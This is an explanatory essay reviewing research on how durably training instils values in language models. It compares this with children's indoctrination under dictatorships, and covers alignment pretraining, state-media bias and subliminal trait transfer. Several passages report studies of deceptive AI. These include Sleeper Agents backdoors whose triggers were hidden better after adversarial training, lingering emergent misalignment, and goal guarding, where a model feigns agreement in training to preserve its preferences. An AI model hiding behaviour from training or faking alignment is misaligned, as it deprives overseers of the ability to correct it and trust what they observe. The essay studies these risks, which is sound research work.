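The idea of teaching values during pretraining is a few years old. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Tomasz Korbak's 2024 doctoral thesis, builds on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) and compares models that received feedback on their text throughout pretraining with models that received it only at the end. Models that received feedback throughout always resisted attempts to provoke bad answers better than models that received it only during the last 330 million tokens, and usually better than those that received it during the last 1.6 billion. This was early work on small models.

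In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on what models learn from text about AI. They trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each, all with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

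The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would, for example, help an AI deceive people, gain resources or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose it before any post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
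|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on scenarios that the documents did not cover, while the bad examples had a small effect, and only on the scenarios they did cover. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the third model leaned away from misbehaviour, but more weakly.

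Documents that directly described how an AI should act also worked much better than fiction. Tice and colleagues added novels to the training data that had been rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these did little to improve the models' answers.

### What post-training left

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text.

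The effects of early training clearly survived, but this was an easy test because post-training also aimed at good behaviour. The model with good early training even became slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety conversations were about misuse and toxic content, while their test questions were about deception and power-seeking.

The model with the bad examples is a harder test, because post-training worked against what it had read. The effect of those examples did not survive, and after post-training the model chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. This may be because a model that has learned more clearly what bad behaviour is can more easily be trained out of it. However, when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the effect lasted through post-training.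 Tice and colleagues say several of these patterns have no clear explanation.

They also tested the good lessons against harmful training. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Learning about well-behaved AI did not prevent this, so the good lessons failed the test of depth. The lessons did survive further training that was not aimed at the model's values.

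These models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. Tice and colleagues could not afford to train several copies of each model to see how much the results vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world.

### Does it matter how early the lessons come?

Tice and colleagues found little sign that moving the good examples to the end of pretraining weakens their effect, as we would expect if early training had a special influence on a model. After post-training, models that saw the examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. Models that saw them only in an extra stage at the very end, about 1% of the training, chose it 15.2% of the time, although they had seen roughly a tenth as many of the documents. Before post-training, the late examples had the larger effect.

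Minder and colleagues found the opposite. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant, and had another model use it to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and others were trained on the same comments only at the end. All the models then had the same post-training.

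Models that had read the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely and chose the safer action more often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Their choices implied that they valued truthfulness and justice most, while the choices of the other models, including those that had read the comments late, implied that they valued learning and creativity most. The early models' advantage over the late ones in avoiding risky choices was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, and 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

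Reading the comments early was better for some things, but models that read them late were at least as good at declining harmful requests when users tried to get round their safeguards. Minder and colleagues suggest that late reading may strengthen the habit of refusing, which post-training then builds on.

Model size does not explain the disagreement, because Tice and colleagues used larger models and still found little benefit from starting early. The difference may lie in what each group taught and tested. Tice and colleagues trained their models on documents describing what AI systems do in particular dilemmas, then tested them with very similar questions. Minder and colleagues used comments that applied general principles to ordinary text, then tested their models on new dilemmas. A model may be able to learn specific answers late but need longer to absorb a general outlook, though neither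 experiment tested this explanation.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measured how safe models remained after further training on mathematics, which is one of the easier tests. When the models generated answers in the usual way, the safest were those whose safety training began after about 20% of pretraining. When a method steered them towards safer answers, safety training from the very start worked best.

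In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of training values in early shrank when post-training used ordinary conversations instead of ones written to express the same constitution. Even post-training that did not oppose the early values could therefore weaken them by not connecting them to the assistant.

### Safety in the first few words

When later training fails to remove what pretraining taught, one reason may be that it changes only a small part of the model's behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) examined Gemma and Llama 2, two families of openly available models, and found that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply. A refusal is usually recognisable from its opening words, so training can produce refusals by changing little else. Later in the reply, the model's predictions stay much closer to those it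 learned in pretraining.

"Deep" here describes how far into a reply the training has an effect, not whether the effect survives later training. The two could be related, since later training has less to change if a disposition depends on a few words. But a model could also behave safely throughout its replies and still lose that behaviour through fine-tuning.

Later research shows that safety training need not be shallow in this sense. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a method that trains models on safety examples in stages, and measures how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with a standard one. Across the whole reply, total suppression was about three times as large with the staged method in all three models tested.

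Models also seem to retain more than their replies show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signals inside a model distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. These signals are strongest at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and much weaker in the words of the reply. So safety training that appears shallow in a model's behaviour may draw on deeper knowledge.

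### Drifting back to pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether models return to what they learned in pretraining. They called this tendency "elasticity", by analogy with a spring.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. If models tend to return to their pretrained state, training a later copy to answer like an earlier one should be easier than the reverse. They measured ease by the training loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

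Going back had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. For the smallest model on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. But some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, and answers from less trained copies may be easier to predict.

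In a second experiment, researchers trained models to write positive film reviews, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on a smaller number of negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started out more positive but lost this faster during the negative training, though the decline slowed after the initial drop. The pattern was similar when the researchers used safe and unsafe answers instead of positive and negative reviews. The initial drop was also faster in larger models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

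Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of data behind each disposition. When a small amount of new training disturbs a model, they argue, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

change in fit to post-training data ≈ (size of pretraining data ÷ size of post-training data) × change in fit to pretraining data

Tice and colleagues' models were trained on about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and 4 billion tokens of sample conversations. By this rule, a small disturbance would damage what the models learned from the conversations roughly 140 times as much as what they learned in pretraining. The rule gives only an order of magnitude. It also relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory.

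The theory attributes pretraining's advantage to its volume of data. It treats the model as if it learned from all the data at once, so order makes no difference. This cannot explain Minder and colleagues' results, because their models were trained on the same comments in the same quantity but behaved differently depending on when that training happened. Order probably matters as well as volume, but the experiments do not yet show how much each contributes.

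These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and Ji and colleagues did not follow a single model through all of pretraining and post-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later extended the idea to individual training examples, to identify which of them pull a model back most strongly.

### Behaviours that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that a disposition can survive training against it comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to do something harmful when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour survived three kinds of safety training. One was adversarial training, which looks for situations where a model misbehaves and trains it to stop. In some cases,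 it taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

This result technically passes the test of depth, since the training was meant to remove unsafe behaviour and failed. But the behaviour was artificial, and it probably survived largely because it was hidden. Safety training corrects what a model does, so there is little to correct when the model behaves well in training. The experiment is much weaker evidence about an openly expressed value, such as a preference for one political system, because that value would show up constantly in later training.

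Undesirable behaviour that nobody planned can also outlast an attempt to correct it. In research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), emergent misalignment arose in realistic post-training. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), further fine-tuning corrected the models' behaviour in situations that resembled a chat, but not in others. A survey of the models' opinions, which would resemble a chat, could therefore have missed the remaining misalignment.

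### State media in the training data

The closest parallel to indoctrination by a regime is training a model on the political text that governments publish online, which developers collect along with the rest of the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this text affects models' answers.

Researchers compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models, with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching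 documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the official text had spread to other pages first.

Companies do not disclose what they train on, so the researchers looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. They gave the models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

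To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained different copies on up to 64,000 government-scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy standard post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. Another model judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's answer.

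All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, the scripted articles most of all. After training on only 6,400 of them, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still described it as autocratic. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

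The effect survived post-training, but this training was in English and unrelated to Chinese politics. The scripted articles were also among the last texts the model read before post-training, and models tend to retain recent text better. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, not how commercial training works.

Commercial models show a pattern consistent with the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, about what chance would produce. When a model did the judging, the figure for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. It was 68.8% for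 Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

Chinese text that the state did not write may also be more favourable to China than English text is, which would produce some of the same difference. Waight and colleagues therefore studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. The less free a country's media, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in the national language compared with English. This is only a correlation, since countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, but it fits the experiment with Llama 2. Good Authority reports that the pattern also appeared in a later audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, so newer post-training has not removed it.

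The slant remained in all these commercial models after extensive post-training. But there is no sign that developers trained them against it, so its survival is not evidence that it is hard to remove. Waight and colleagues expect that companies could remove the difference between languages with extensive fine-tuning, although the models might then have the same slant in every language.

Governments can also influence models directly. China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes such deliberate intervention from bias that models pick up from their data. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions they compared, a figure that combines the effects of both. *Large language models reflect the ideology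 of their creators* likewise notes that a company's home region affects its choice of data, languages and moderation rules, so outsiders can hardly tell which of these produced an answer.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual model filtered its Russian-language text before training to remove state propaganda. They filtered by topic as well as by source because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state on subjects such as LGBT rights, so even text from ordinary websites tends to be one-sided. Filtering can remove the official view from the training data, but it cannot add the opposing articles that Russians were not free to publish.

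## How far does the comparison between indoctrinated children and trained AI models hold?

The Nazi regime taught antisemitism to children early and on a massive scale, and the German surveys show that some of them still held to it half a century after the regime fell. If training a model is like raising a child, this seems to imply that AI developers should instill the values they want to last early in training.

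Comparisons between machines and children go back at least to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers could build a "child machine" and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), he thought an adult mind came from its initial state, its education and its other experience, and he expected the machine's teacher might not understand what was going on inside it. In *Raising good robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini asked whether parenting methods could teach robots morals.

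In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for teaching models values early. They argue that values added only after pretraining are shallow and easy for users to bypass. They propose raising a model "much like a child", with values in the text from the first token. Developers would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I", who reads *Moby Dick* or learns about forestry from a kind grandfather, and would order it from simple to complex. They report no experiments. They warn in a footnote against relying too heavily on intuitions that treat models as human, but add that humans are the only example we have of aligning an organism with general intelligence.

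Some writers on discussion forums make comparisons that are closer to indoctrination. *Analogy of AI alignment as raising a child* compares developers to religious parents, who try hard to pass on their values and sometimes fail. *Paternal narrative approach to AI alignment* likens Anthropic, which trains its models on a written constitution, to a "religious cult parent". Comparing a dictatorship's pupils to a model in pretraining goes further, and is an inference from two separate bodies of research.

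### Which stage of training is the childhood?

Aydin and colleagues treat pretraining as the model's childhood. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) instead compares a model's architecture and pretraining to a child's innate structure, and alignment training to upbringing at home and at school. The table sets out both versions.

| Human life | Pretraining as childhood | Pretraining as inheritance |
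|---|---|---|
| What a newborn brings | The network's design | The network's design and its pretraining |
| School under the regime | Pretraining | Post-training |
| Life after the regime fell | Post-training and later fine-tuning | Later fine-tuning, including by customers |

If pretraining is like childhood, the comparison suggests instilling lasting values then. If it is like inheritance, the comparison suggests instilling them in post-training, as developers already do. Pretraining resembles childhood because the model learns its language and most of its facts then. It resembles inheritance because there is usually no assistant yet to hold values, only a model that can imitate many different writers.

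Surveys of Germans cannot show which version is right, but researchers experimenting on AI models do not need to know, since they can introduce a lesson at any stage of training and measure what remains.

### What the human findings would predict

In the surveys behind Pop-Eleches and Tucker's book, a year lived under communism in adulthood reduced support for markets more than a year in childhood did. If models learned in the same way, late training would last at least as well as early training. In experiments on models, Tice and colleagues found little benefit from starting early, while Minder and colleagues found a clear benefit for general values.

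Minder and colleagues conclude that developers should raise a model with its values from the start. But three of them, Aydin, Anderson and West, had already written the essay proposing the idea, so a replication by another group would be valuable. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, however, reports that the models with the earliest safety lessons did not always give the safest replies, although earlier lessons made it easier to tell safe from harmful text by looking at the model's internal signals.

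**Lessons that fit.** Nazi teaching had more effect in places where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914. The counterpart in a model would be a lesson that works better when it suits the character the model already plays. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested something close to this by fine-tuning two large language models on short stories about helpful and dismissive people. When another character told them not to do something, the helpful people started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the assistant was more likely to bring up bees. When the researchers told a model to be unhelpful, it took after the dismissive characters instead.

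The assistant also copied characters from universities such as Yale and Cambridge more than characters from less prestigious ones, although the university played no part in the stories.

This matches the German pattern well, but not perfectly. Many German children already heard the prejudice at home, whereas the assistant had no earlier leaning towards bees, and the stories matched only its manner. The stories also came late, in fine-tuning, so they show what helps a late lesson work but give little evidence about the advantage of early ones.

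About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites in later life, so Nazi schooling did not leave most of its pupils with extreme views. Training could also fall short with AI models, either by working on only some of the models that receive it or by showing up in only some of one model's answers.

On the first possibility, models appear more uniform than children. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), researchers looked for datasets that gave a small model an unexpected behaviour, then trained five other models on the same data. In 72% of cases the behaviour became more common in all five, though any statistically clear rise counted. By a similarly low standard, Nazi schooling also affected more than one pupil in ten, because the rest of the generation were slightly more hostile to Jews than expected.

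The second possibility is common. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which featured an adviser who gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user, up from 0.3% before the training, and in none with a polite one.

Indoctrination that only partly succeeds has different consequences in people and in AI models. A committed antisemite lives among people who may contradict him, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights. A developer who releases a million copies of a model with a rare bad habit therefore releases the habit in all of them.

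The gap between East and West Germans narrowed only a little more after 2002, mostly because younger people replaced older ones. Replacement should matter even more for AI models, because conversations do not change a model's weights. Unless its developer trains it further, a model's values stay the same until a newer model replaces it.

However, a newer model can pick up the same biases as older ones if it learns from the same web text. GPT-5.5, for example, still had the slant towards governments that control their media, although the evidence on commercial models cannot show whether web text preserved it.

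### The best case for the analogy

*Lost but not erased* (2026) strengthens the analogy with evidence that early lessons can leave lasting traces in a network that has none of a child's biology. Researchers trained neural speech models on one language and then switched them completely to another, much as happens to a child adopted abroad. The first language left traces inside the networks even where it left no measurable skill. The networks' ability to learn did not decline over time, so similar traces in adopted children need not come entirely from a critical period fixed by biology. The order of lessons may therefore matter in many systems that learn.

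However, these traces gave the networks a basis for later learning, not a working skill. A developer needs good values to govern what a model does, so a hidden trace of them would be of little use if the model behaved badly. Learning tolerance also requires people to reject antisemitism, while learning a second language does not require anyone to reject the first.

Viteri makes a broader argument for the analogy in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He imagines an AI with a loving family and peers to play with, and argues that for a sufficiently capable system, training data and procedure would matter more than hardware and architecture.

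In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks why AIs would not internalise moral prohibitions when most children do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, replies that raising a child works through complicated human mechanisms, and that nobody should expect the same result from an AI built by anything like present methods. He adds that it would not be enough for a few parts of the process to go as they do in children.

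Yudkowsky's objection applies to the Nazi case. Preschool children already favour their own group, so Nazi lessons built on an existing tendency. A network starts without this tendency, though it may learn it from human writing. The experiments with stories and languages suggest that some human-like patterns appear in networks, but each pattern has to be tested separately.

### Competition, pretence and company

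Under a dictatorship, parents, churches and memories of earlier times competed with the school. In pretraining, the added lessons compete with the rest of the training text. In experiments by Minder and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues, those lessons were at most about 1% of the text. A regime that surrounds children with its message does the opposite, so these experiments are a poor match for the word "massively" in the argument. They show that a small share of well-chosen text can have a large effect.

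A developer can also remove competing views from a model's training text, whereas no regime fully managed to keep them from children. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested a model trained only on safe text. Straight after pretraining, it was the least safe of the models when researchers asked it to continue harmful requests. Earlier research suggested that a model with little knowledge of harmful material is more likely to comply with such requests. A one-sided education may therefore give a model weaker values than an education that includes the other side and explains what is wrong with it.

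People could also pretend to agree. An East German pupil might recite the right answers in civics because she wanted a university place. Tice and colleagues discuss a similar worry about models, called goal guarding, in which a model recognises that it is in training and feigns agreement to keep its existing preferences. *Alignment midtraining for animals* makes the related point that a model that had learned to play a deceptive assistant would behave in training just as an honest one would.

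The pupil had views from home to protect, whereas a model's earlier preferences must have come from training. Developers therefore have a reason to shape a model's values early, even if early values don't last longer. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with good tendencies at the start of post-training may be less likely to acquire a bad goal and protect it, but they have not tested this.

Germans who had learned antisemitism at school went on living among others who had learned it too. AI models do not live in such a community, but people decide which models to keep and copy. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows mathematically that when agents multiply according to how they behave, the judgements that persist depend on what their environment rewards. On this account, good early values could disappear if customers and developers kept choosing models that lacked them. The theory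 describes an idealised learner, and the paper's experiments do not show that deployed language models work the same way.

### Retraining and repeated experiments

After 1945 the Allies could dismiss teachers and make people watch films about the camps, but they could not alter anyone's mind directly, the way a developer can change a model's weights. According to a comment on the dialogue between Alexander and Yudkowsky, a child's own brain determines what counts as a reward, so parents influence it only indirectly, whereas programmers can write an AI's reward function as they like.

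The durability of early values matters most when someone else takes over the training, as happens with models whose weights are public. Like a fallen regime, the original developer then has no control over what is taught. A developer who keeps control may prefer values that are easier to change, because mistakes made in early training would also last. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires committing to one set of values at the outset, and that a model trained this way might not adapt easily to very different purposes.

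Researchers can also copy a model and train each copy on different data. *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 four times on each set of 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 were harmful. Since the copies start out identical and differ only in their training data, there are no age, period or cohort effects to separate.

Experiments can therefore answer the question about AI without the analogy. The remaining obstacles are practical, since the pretraining experiments so far have used small models, and these models' answers to test questions may not predict how they act.

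### Traits that pass from one model to another

Children can learn a fallen regime's values from parents who lived under it. Similarly, developers often train AI models on the answers of older models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that contain no mention of it, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says a cat.

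In the closest experiment to a family line, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues extended this to ten generations (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026). They fine-tuned a teacher model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the teacher generated, then trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time, the first generation in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

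In Bisin and Verdier's model of families, if no one else has the trait, the share that keeps it is multiplied in each generation by τ, the chance of direct transmission. With the 0.556 of the first step repeated ten times, almost nothing would have remained:

0.556¹⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The actual loss after the first step was much slower, averaging about 10% per generation, since (0.211 ÷ 0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90. The first step was different because its teacher had learned from text about owls, while all later generations learned only from numbers. The figures 0.556 and 0.211 are shares of one model's answers, so they are only loosely comparable with the share of German children who took up a parent's antisemitism, which was at most about half.

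The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that opens each conversation, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned owls, but the students' internal signals were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. When the researchers added the students' shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in about 19% of answers, even without the standard instruction. Surveys of people can't detect unexpressed beliefs in this way.

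Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lines because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rate of decline may not be typical. In another line, the teacher answered mostly in words, which left its students very little data, and the trait died out.

Nief and colleagues consider the phenomenon fragile. They found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the opening instruction. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instruction was the same as in training and in 12.9% when there was none, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

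In these experiments the teacher and student also began as copies of the same model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers carried a bias between different families of models, and none of the defences they tried reliably detected it. Dong, Liu and colleagues also found transfer between families, though it was noisier, in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026).

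Dong and colleagues found that the amount of data matters too. The teacher's favourite animal stood out from the alternatives in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. With little data, the student of a teacher that preferred tigers might prefer lions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. Similarly, a child may take on a milder form of a parent's view.

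The main difference from families is that a model may acquire a trait from an earlier model's output even after a developer deletes every mention of the trait, whereas a German father who never spoke about Jews probably passed on less of his antisemitism.

Improvements do not reliably pass from teacher to student either. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined student models that learned from teacher models whose biases researchers had reduced. In many cases the students relied on misleading patterns more than their teachers did. This is a reason for caution about Aydin and colleagues' proposal to have today's models rewrite training text so that a student holds those models' values more firmly than the models themselves do. Minder and colleagues used an existing model to write their comments, and the student adopted the values in them, but they did not test whether the student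 held those values more firmly than the model that wrote the comments.
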